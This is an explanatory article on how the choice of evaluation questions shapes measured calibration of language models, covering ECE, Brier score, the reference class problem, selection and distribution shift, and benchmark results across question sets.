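# How the choice of evaluation questions determines language model calibration

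## What does it mean to say that a language model is calibrated?

A language model is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% are correct. Confidence here means the probability of being correct that the model states or that someone computes from its outputs. People use these probabilities to decide which answers to check, and software that acts on a model's answers uses them to decide when to stop and ask a human. Measuring calibration requires a set of questions, but people usually say "this model is calibrated" without specifying which set.

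In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that reads text and returns a choice from a predefined list, with a probability for each option. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), named the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the goal is for answers with an 80% probability to be correct about 80% of the time. This goal doesn't specify which questions are counted. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no model can promise this in general, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. For example, two companies can agree on what spam is and still receive very different mail. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same message, so its probabilities may match the actual frequencies of spam at one company but not at the other.

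Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, ran Jev a week later on messages from Banking77, a public dataset that sorts customers' requests to a bank into 77 kinds. Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 1.0, but on only 44% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. TypeSafe could still be right, since a model can be calibrated on its maker's questions but not on a bank's. However, a bank could not have treated confidences in the middle of Jev's scale as the probability that an answer was right. Islam then used 50 labelled messages to fit a temperature, a single number that rescales all the probabilities, which reduced the error by a third.

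Some failures can't be explained this way. Molas also relays a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads, even though the prompt contained the right probability.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. The model then writes something like "I am 80% sure" next to its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and downstream programs see only the generated text, so they rely on verbalized confidence, along with looser signals such as hedging and refusals. The stated numbers tend to be high and round. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they averaged 88% across its question sets and that models tended to round to the nearest 5%.

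A second method computes confidence from the model's internal probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can be used as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, the confidence can be the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often take the T-th root of this product, where T is the number of tokens, so that long answers do not score low merely because of their length. But the product is the probability of only one wording, and the probability of a single answer is split among all its wordings, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

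One way to measure a model's confidence is to check how often its repeated answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) puts the same question to a model several times, with random sampling, and uses a second model to reduce each response to a short canonical answer. The most frequent answer counts as the prediction, and its share of the samples is the confidence. If seven responses in ten reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Measured this way, base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were well calibrated on question-answering tasks. Training models to follow instructions broke the calibration, and so did having them reason step by step before answering.

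Researchers can also train a model to predict whether it will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, did this with ten models on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed the model's accuracy. In other domains, it followed how concentrated the model's answers were on one option, which doesn't help identify errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

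These numbers can differ for the same model on the same question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared stated confidence with internal probabilities in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, and found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated on three benchmarks, often with half the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that evaluators should always name the signal they test.

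The right confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give one confidence before they start reasoning and another after they have answered. The first estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second estimates the chance that the answer it gave is correct. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 0.6 before an attempt and much lower after a failed one.

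### The definition and its measures

In symbols, a model is calibrated when

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every confidence c that it gives. The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that its confidence is c. To see what this probability ranges over, imagine the procedure that would estimate it. Draw a question at random from some population, let the model answer, and write down the confidence and whether the answer was correct. Do this many times, keep only the draws with confidence c, and count the fraction correct. The population of questions, with the relative frequency of each, is the question distribution. It does not appear in the formula, but change it and the fraction may change, with the model exactly as before. Nakkiran and colleagues make the dependence explicit: their definition "depends crucially on the distribution".

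The procedure has a second source of chance, because most language models sample their answers and may answer the same question differently on another run. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the correctness of a single response from the model's expected accuracy on a question over endless repetitions, and treats calibration to each as a different property. Unless stated otherwise, the discussion below is about single responses and the chance that comes from drawing the questions.

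Evaluation sets are finite and models give many different confidences, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point falls below the diagonal when the bin's confidence exceeds its accuracy, and above it when accuracy is higher.

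Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives only three different confidences, so each confidence can have its own bin.

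| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18. The direction of the gaps has dropped out, since ECE ignores signs. For that one compares averages: mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy 0.70, so the model's overconfidence on these ten questions, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.08. (A negative difference is underconfidence.)

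The single answer at 0.5 contributes as much to ECE as the five at 0.9 combined. A bin with one answer can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1, so at a confidence of 0.5 the gap is large whether the answer is right or wrong. Merging the two lower bins gives one bin of five questions, with a mean confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.6, and lowers ECE from 0.18 to 0.08 without changing any answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that authors rarely justify their choice of bins, which seems fair, given how much that choice can change ECE.

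Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error uses the same bins but squares each gap before averaging, then takes the square root of the average, so large gaps count for more. For the ten questions, it is the square root of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.21.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.26, which gives a score of 0.226, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But chance raises the score as well as bad judgment. For the problem that a model solves six times in ten, a confidence of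 0.6 is exactly right, yet its expected Brier score against single responses is 0.24. Yang and colleagues prove that this excess always equals the variance in the correctness of the responses, and it disappears when they score confidence against expected accuracy instead.

### A constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated

The model in the example got seven out of ten answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.7, all ten would fall in one bin with a confidence and an accuracy of 0.7, and the ECE would be zero. The model would be perfectly calibrated by the definition, but its confidence scores would not help a user tell which three answers are wrong. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that predicts its average accuracy for every question looks well calibrated when judged by ECE alone.

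A model that gives each of the three groups in the table its observed accuracy as confidence (0.8, 0.5 and 1.0) also has an ECE of zero on these ten questions. The Brier score distinguishes this model, at 0.18, from the one with constant confidence, at 0.21. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, also distinguishes them, because a constant confidence never ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Careful papers therefore report the Brier score or AUROC beside ECE.

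The constant confidence of 0.7 reflects only the model's average accuracy on the first set of questions. If the model reports the same confidence on another set, where it gets 40% right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3 and its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.33. The ECE of a constant is the distance between that constant and the model's average accuracy on the set, so it is above zero on any set where average accuracy is not 70%.

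No serious model gives the same confidence to every answer, but a model comes close if its confidences all stay near its average accuracy on the questions it was tuned on. A low ECE on similar questions would not reveal this.

The Brier score also depends on the question set. If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy a, its Brier score is a(1 − a), which is 0.21 on a set where it gets 70% right and 0.09 on a set where it gets 90% right. Lower scores are better, so the model scores much better on the second set, but only because the questions are easier.

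### The reference class problem

Statisticians and philosophers knew of this difficulty long before language models existed. In 1876 the English logician John Venn considered how to find the probability that a certain John Smith will live another year. One could look up how many men like him do, but the answer depends on which men are counted. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 men living in India and 20 in 100 men with cancer, and Smith belongs to all three groups. Narrowing the group helps only up to a point, because few men share all of Smith's traits and there is soon too little data. Sometimes neither of two groups contains the other. Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten consumptives, and asked what to tell a consumptive Englishman. Both frequencies can be true, but they don't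 determine whether Madeira is likely to help him.

The reference class is the group whose observed frequency serves as the probability for a single case, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem of choosing it. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem isn't limited to accounts that define probability as frequency, and that the other main accounts also face it in some form if they are to give any guidance about what to expect. He suggested treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On that view, a probability is incomplete unless it specifies the class, as in the probability of survival given membership of a certain class.

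Like John Smith, a question put to a language model belongs to several groups. Suppose a nurse asks in Portuguese about the dose of a heart drug, and the model answers with 80% confidence. Her question belongs with other medical questions, with other questions in Portuguese, and with the other questions she asks. Of the answers the model gives with 80% confidence, perhaps 85% are correct for medical questions and 60% for questions in Portuguese. The model's 80% is then too low for the medical group and too high for the Portuguese group.

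An ECE computed on a benchmark takes the benchmark's fixed list of questions as its reference class, though researchers usually don't say so. The benchmark's makers may have picked those questions because they were easy to grade or because they distinguished between models. Nakkiran and colleagues state that their reference class is whichever evaluation set is of interest, such as TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, or GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For most widely used models, developers publish no calibration figure to compare with such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of calibration, although GPT-4's report had included one.

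Researchers have proposed ways to choose the class deliberately, and stricter definitions require calibration within many groups at once. An ECE computed on a benchmark alone uses neither approach. It estimates the error on questions drawn at random from the benchmark, and the nurse's questions came from elsewhere.

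## Why can one model be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another?

We can think of the benchmark's questions and the nurse's as two selections from one larger pool. A model that is calibrated on the pool may or may not be calibrated on a selection, depending on how the questions were chosen. Bayes' theorem gives the exact condition.

Write C for the model's confidence in its answer to a question, Y for correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and S for the event that the question is in the selection. Among the answers with confidence c, Bayes' theorem says that

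P(Y=1 | C=c, S) = P(Y=1 | C=c) × P(S | C=c, Y=1) / P(S | C=c)

Calibration on the pool means that P(Y=1 | C=c) = c, so

P(Y=1 | C=c, S) = c × P(S | C=c, Y=1) / P(S | C=c)

The fraction is the chance that a right answer with confidence c is selected, divided by the chance that any answer with confidence c, right or wrong, is selected. If the two chances are equal, accuracy stays at c. If right answers are more likely to be selected, accuracy rises above c and the model is underconfident on the selection. If they are less likely to be selected, accuracy falls below c and the model is overconfident. The model therefore stays calibrated exactly when selection is independent of correctness among answers with the same confidence.

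Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive an equivalent condition for Microsoft's advertising system, where a model scores how likely an ad is to be relevant to a search and filters then discard many of the ads. In their example, 1,000 ads have a score of about 0.10, and 100 of them are relevant. A filter keeps 200 ads, of which 40 are relevant. It therefore keeps 0.4 of the relevant ads and 0.2 of all ads, so the formula gives the share of surviving ads that are relevant as 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2. This is twice the share their score implies, although the model has not changed.

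### Selecting by confidence, by a feature or by correctness

Keeping only the answers with confidence above 0.7 leaves a calibrated model calibrated. Right and wrong answers given with the same confidence have the same chance of being kept, so the fraction is 1. A model that declines questions below a confidence threshold makes this kind of selection. The ECE of an imperfectly calibrated model can still change, because the selection changes how much each bin counts. In the earlier table of ten questions, dropping the single answer at 0.5 lowers ECE from 0.18 to 0.14, although accuracy at 0.9 and 0.7 stays the same.

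Selecting by a feature of the question is less safe. Suppose there are two types of question, A about well-documented facts and B about obscure ones. Among the answers to which the model gives a confidence of 0.8, it is right on 95% of type A and 65% of type B. Accuracy at 0.8 then depends on the mix:

| Share of type A among answers at 0.8 | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | −0.15 |
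| 90% | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.68 | +0.12 |
| 0% | 0.65 | +0.15 |

At a confidence of 0.8, the model is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of type A and type B questions, underconfident when 90% are type A, and overconfident when 90% are type B. Keeping every A question and one in nine B questions turns the equal mix into one that is 90% type A. This keeps about 64% of the right answers and 56% of all answers, so accuracy rises by a factor of 1.15, from 0.8 to 0.92. The selection breaks calibration, even though it is made without checking which answers are right, because question type carries information about correctness that the confidence of 0.8 leaves out. If both types had an accuracy of 0.8 at that confidence, the model would be calibrated there on any mix of the two.

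The worst case is selection by correctness itself. Suppose someone keeps every wrong answer and one right answer in four, whatever the confidence. This is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one. The selection divides the odds by four at every confidence:

| Confidence | Odds before | Odds after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
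| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 24.75 | 0.96 |

After this selection, no confidence strictly between 0 and 1 is still correct, but the odds at 0.9 are still 2.25 times the odds at 0.8. Selection that depends only on the outcome leaves odds ratios unchanged, as a lemma in *Multi-Source Causal Inference Using Control Variates* (2021) shows. Higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy, and anyone who knew the factor of four could correct every confidence level with the same adjustment. Benchmark makers select in a related way when they keep the questions that models fail.

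But two real sets of cases rarely differ only in their success rate. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied a program that monitors coding agents and predicts whether they will succeed. Cao applied it to agents that were not in its training data and corrected its confidence using each new agent's true success rate. Large errors remained in two cases, about 0.14 when the program predicted that GPT-5 mini would succeed and about 0.11 when it predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail.

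### How opposite errors cancel

In the equal mix, the model is underconfident by 0.15 on type A and overconfident by 0.15 on type B. ECE averages the answers within each bin before taking the absolute value of the gap, so the two errors cancel to zero. Computing the gap at 0.8 confidence separately for each type gives 0.15 for both.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests Laya, a model that picks from a list of options, on 1,065 items and finds an ECE of 0.073. Computing ECE separately for each kind of question and averaging the results gives 0.143. Laya was underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options, which made up most of the items, and overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more.

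Some of that increase could come from noisy bins in small groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an average over groups can exceed the pooled figure even when calibration is perfect, and recommends also reporting the signed gap for each group. In its data, a pooled error of 0.125 was the average of two large errors with opposite signs. Recalibrating on the pooled data reduced the figure to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect but does not show the cancellation.

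Finding such groups normally requires guessing them in advance. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) instead trains a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors among neighbours. The paper applies this method to twelve base models on four benchmarks. Some models were overconfident almost everywhere, so there was little underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence in the overall error. But in 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the worse of the two regions the method found (one overconfident, one underconfident) had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall error. In those 18 pairs, the worse region held 41% of the test examples on average.

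The pooled figure does not capture the grouping loss, which is the variation in the true probability of being right among questions with the same confidence. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns each person in a group a 60% chance of having cancer. Everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, but only 20% of another.

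With the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance in accuracy among question types that receive the same confidence. In the equal mix of A and B, each type's accuracy is 0.15 from the average, so the grouping loss at 0.8 is 0.15², or 0.0225. The expected Brier score there is 0.16. It would fall to 0.1375 if the model gave each type its own accuracy as confidence. The difference is the grouping loss, which ECE does not measure.

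Ordinary recalibration doesn't help, because it changes every confidence of, say, 0.8 to the same new number, whatever the question. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier until its overall calibration curve was good, but it was still strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a language model example where recalibration improved the Brier score but the grouping loss rose by a fifth.

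### What would make calibration portable

In the example, the model would be calibrated on every mix of the two types if it gave type A answers a confidence of 0.95 and type B answers a confidence of 0.65. A set with 90% type A would just have more answers at 0.95.

The same argument works for any number of features. Let X stand for all the features of a question that the model's confidence takes into account, and suppose the confidence equals P(Y=1 | X=x) for every x. If selection depends only on X and on chance, the model answers the selected questions with features x correctly as often as before, so its confidence still matches its accuracy on them. To stay calibrated across question sets, the model's confidence must therefore take into account every feature on which the sets differ, except those that add no information about correctness once the confidence is known.

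Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that if a model is calibrated on each of several sets, then once its confidence is known, knowing which set a case came from doesn't help predict the outcome. They imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, when 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may be relying on a clue that means different things in the two hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

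In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved a related theorem. A forecaster who bases each day's probability on everything he knows must expect to be calibrated on any set of days he picks using that knowledge, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the outcome. His expectation may be wrong, but the theorem suggests one thing to check when calibration fails on a selection, which is whether the forecaster ignored information used to make it. For example, a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated over the whole year. But if rain tends to follow rain, his forecasts are too low on days after a wet day, because he ignored the previous day's weather.

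Training a model to predict well moves it partway towards this ideal, even when the ideal isn't an explicit goal. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that a model's average calibration gap within a group is at most 2√(excess / share). The share is the group's fraction of the data. For the Brier score, the excess is the model's score minus the best score possible for a predictor that knows all the features and the group. With an excess of 0.001, a group that makes up half the data has a gap of at most 0.09. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 0.63, which still allows severe miscalibration. A good overall score therefore guarantees little about calibration on a rare language or an unusual topic.

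Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. The groups can also be weightings of the questions. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result that a multicalibrated model stays calibrated on a new set of questions if the collection includes the weights that turn the old set into the new one. For example, the weights that turn an equal mix of type A and type B questions into one that is 90% type A are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. However, someone has to include the right weights in the collection before knowing what the new set looks like.

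The problem is harder when the selection depends on a feature that the model never sees. Somani and colleagues simulated this with public data from the advertising company Criteo. They calibrated one model's scores and let a second model choose which tenth of the cases to keep. The selection moved the average error by less than one percentage point when both models had the same features, and by about seven when the second model had features that the first lacked. On a second dataset, withholding features made little consistent difference. In Microsoft's live system, ECE rose from under 0.02 at the model's output to about 0.08 just before the auction, and nearly all of the change in average error came from selection among ads with similar scores.

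A language model sees the text of a question, so it can in principle use the language, topic and phrasing to set its confidence. It usually doesn't see why someone is asking. If a nurse looks up the easy doses herself and asks the model only about the rest, her questions may be harder than questions with the same wording from someone else.

One can also recalibrate on the selected cases, which cut the error before the auction by roughly two thirds at Microsoft. But if the confidence helps decide which cases are selected, recalibrating changes the selection. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) gives an example with two ads that share one predicted click rate. People click the first ad 70% of the time and the second 10%, and the first advertiser bids more. When the prediction is 0.7, the system shows both ads and the observed click rate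 is 0.4. When the prediction is 0.4, the system shows only the first ad and the observed rate is 0.7, so recalibration alternates between the two predictions forever.

### When the relation changes too

So far only the mix of questions has changed, while accuracy on each type has stayed the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. In concept shift, the relation between a question and correctness changes. For example, a model might give the same answer, with the same confidence, to the question of who governs a country before and after an election. If the election changes the leader, that answer becomes wrong. If enough type A questions are like this, accuracy on type A might fall from 0.95 to 0.70, and a confidence of 0.95 on type A would be too high in any mix.

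The two companies in Molas's argument agreed on what spam is, so they differed only in the mail they received. If they disagreed about what counts as spam, the same message could be spam at one company and not at the other, and no probability computed from the message alone could be right at both. The model would need the company's identity as an input, or someone would have to collect labelled examples from each company.

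van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, shows how both kinds of change arise in medicine. A model that predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol works from causes to an effect. A new clinic may have older patients, but the risk at a given age and cholesterol level should be similar, so calibration can carry over. A model that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms works from effects back to a cause. Where the disease is more common, the same symptoms make it more likely. If they imply a probability of 0.8 where one patient in five is ill, they imply 0.94 where half are, by the same arithmetic as selection by correctness. The model still ranks patients equally well, but its probabilities are too low.

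The result for heart attacks assumes that the model's probability is right for every combination of features. Types A and B show that calibration at each confidence level is not enough.

Whether a change counts as a changed mix or a changed relation depends on which features the evaluator records. If the share of obscure questions within a topic goes up, accuracy on that topic falls. This is a changed mix, but it looks like a changed relation between topic and accuracy if the evaluator records only each question's topic and not how obscure it is.

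### Why a low ECE on many benchmarks is not proof

Suppose a model has an ECE near zero on ten benchmarks. If types A and B are equally common among the answers given with 0.8 confidence on all ten, the benchmarks have only repeated the same test. On a set with 90% type B, the model would still be overconfident by 0.12. Van Amsterdam similarly concludes that if a medical model's calibration and its ability to rank patients both stay the same in every test setting, the settings were probably not very different.

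Benchmarks with different mixes of question types are more informative. If answers given with 0.8 confidence are exactly 80% accurate both when 50% of them are to type A questions and when 90% are, and the relation between confidence and accuracy within each type hasn't changed, then both types must be 80% accurate at that confidence. Checking k types this way takes k benchmarks whose mixes differ enough. Wald and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a simplified statistical model, in which the number of datasets has to be more than twice the number of unreliable features. Questions to a language model differ in language, topic, length, phrasing and the age of the facts, among other things, and the combinations far outnumber the available benchmarks.

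A model that is perfectly calibrated on each of ten benchmarks is also calibrated on any mixture of them, but it may be miscalibrated on a type of question that none of them includes.

Low calibration errors can also have less interesting causes. A model that reports nearly the same confidence on every question could have a low error on every benchmark if the benchmarks are similarly difficult. If an evaluator recalibrates the model separately on each of ten benchmarks, the low errors describe ten different versions of its confidence.

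Calibration on varied sets is still evidence of how a model will do on new ones. When Wald and colleagues trained or adjusted classifiers to be calibrated on several sets at once, the classifiers did better on sets they had not seen. A new benchmark adds more evidence if it differs from the others in something that affects accuracy at a given confidence.

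## How far does measured calibration move between question sets?

It can move far enough to turn overconfidence into underconfidence. In the study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues had 11 models answer questions from six sets and state a confidence for each answer. They preregistered the study, meaning that they fixed their analysis plan in advance. Overall, mean confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were correct. The separate sets look quite different. Averaging the published figures for five of them over the 11 models gives:

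| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT English | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is true | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT logic | Puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |

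This pattern of overconfidence on hard question sets and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect, and psychologists had long known of it in people. Anyone who tested only on SAT English and SciQ would have concluded that these models were underconfident.

The LSAT average combines four models for which the puzzles were easy with seven for which they were hard. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models solved over 95% of the puzzles. GPT-o3 was underconfident by 15 points, and the other three were overconfident by less than five. The remaining seven models solved 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%.

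The ranking of the models changes too. GPT-o3 had the lowest ECE of the 11 models on BoolQ (0.04) and the highest on SciQ (0.15). Its mean confidence was 83% on both, but its accuracy was 86% on BoolQ and 98% on SciQ.

### Changing the difficulty and nothing else

These sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a sixth, LifeEval, in which the task stays the same. The model learns, for example, that an American man has lived to at least 25. It guesses the age at which he will die and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

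p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the probability that a person of that sex and minimum age survives to age i, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each guess has a known probability of being right, so luck in single outcomes doesn't affect the comparison.

With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% probability of being right. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the probability of being right was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose too little between the two margins, by 46 percentage points, while the probability of being right rose by 82.

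Models that the paper classes as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted their confidence much better than the chat models. Their guesses were barely better, with a mean probability of being correct of 54% against 53%, when the best possible guesses would have reached 57%. But their average ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the chat models, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48. The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, as a slope where 0 means that confidence keeps up with difficulty and 1 means roughly that it ignores difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996.

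Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. A judge model found clear use of specific table values in just over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. It found almost no such use in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, yet both models had lower slopes than five of the six chat models. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole difference between the reasoning and chat models, which also differ in size and age.

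A model that was well calibrated on LifeEval could be poorly calibrated on another question set. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.06 on LifeEval but 0.45 on HaluEval, where it was the worst calibrated of the 11 models. Its mean confidence in the answers supplied by HaluEval was 96%, although nearly half of them were false.

Hard questions don't always produce overconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 each of four kinds. One kind was meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models tended to give these answers a confidence of 25%, the chance level for four options, and the better models were right more often than that, perhaps because the true option was often more plausible than the invented ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated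 model, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. A model can lower its confidence when a question's wording shows that nobody could know the answer, but the wording gives less warning of an obscure fact or a trap in a puzzle.

### Moving a fitted correction

A developer who finds that a model is overconfident can fit a correction on labelled questions. The correction may not suit other questions.

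In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence that answers convey through wording such as "probably" or "I believe". Three language models, standing in for human readers, rated how sure each answer sounded. Averaged over five open models, overconfidence was 0.05 on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 0.29 on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 0.36 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Mean confidence ratings were between 0.78 and 0.84 on all three sets, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points from MMLU to TruthfulQA.

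The researchers then used Platt scaling, which corrects confidence with a slope and an intercept on the log-odds scale. They fitted these two numbers on 30% of one set and applied the correction to the rest of that set and to the other two. Another model rewrote each answer with hedges that matched the corrected confidence. The table shows how much of the calibration error this removed.

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
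|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 22% | 47% | 40% |

Every correction helped on every set, but the one from MMLU, where there was little overconfidence to correct, did little for TruthfulQA. Corrections transferred best between sets with similar overconfidence, and the one from TruthfulQA did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0 than SQuAD 2.0's own. This is probably because how sure an answer sounded on SQuAD 2.0 had almost no relation to whether it was right (AUROC 0.50), so the correction could do little except lower every confidence towards the average accuracy. A correction that does this also works on another set with a similar average accuracy.

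Models' confidence was also off in the same direction on all three sets. On a set like SAT English, where models are underconfident, a correction that lowers confidence would make calibration worse.

A correction can make calibration worse even when it is fitted and tested within one subject. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrated the token probabilities of nine reasoning models without labels, using agreement between two responses to the same question as a substitute for correctness. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.10 to about 0.05 when they fitted and tested on the same set of problems. When they fitted on GSM8K and tested on PolyMath, a multilingual collection, or the other way round, average ECE was 0.14, worse than with no correction. Corrections still helped when moved between groups of languages,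 lowering ECE from 0.14 to 0.08, and between general question-answering sets, lowering it from 0.29 to 0.18.

### Moving trained confidence

Training a model to state its confidence might carry over better than a two-number correction, since the model can respond to each question. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and then tested them on three other sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They compared their own method, CALIBER, with CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method that asks for confidence only before the model starts reasoning. For the larger of their two models, which has 30 billion parameters, the results were:

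| Question set | CALIBER accuracy | CALIBER ECE | CoCA-lite accuracy | CoCA-lite ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (as in training) | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.828 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 0.580 | 0.025 | 0.614 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA | 0.570 | 0.111 | 0.621 | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.399 | 0.049 | 0.756 |

Training apparently taught the CoCA-lite model little beyond its average accuracy on mathematics, although the two methods look equally good on that set. If the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.805, its calibration errors on the four sets would have been 0.023, 0.191, 0.184 and 0.756, all within 0.001 of the measured errors. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones there.

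A fitted correction can have the same weakness. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a single fitted temperature removed most of the calibration error. But for one model, Jais, it left nearly every confidence close to the average accuracy, and confidence only weakly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC at most 0.60).

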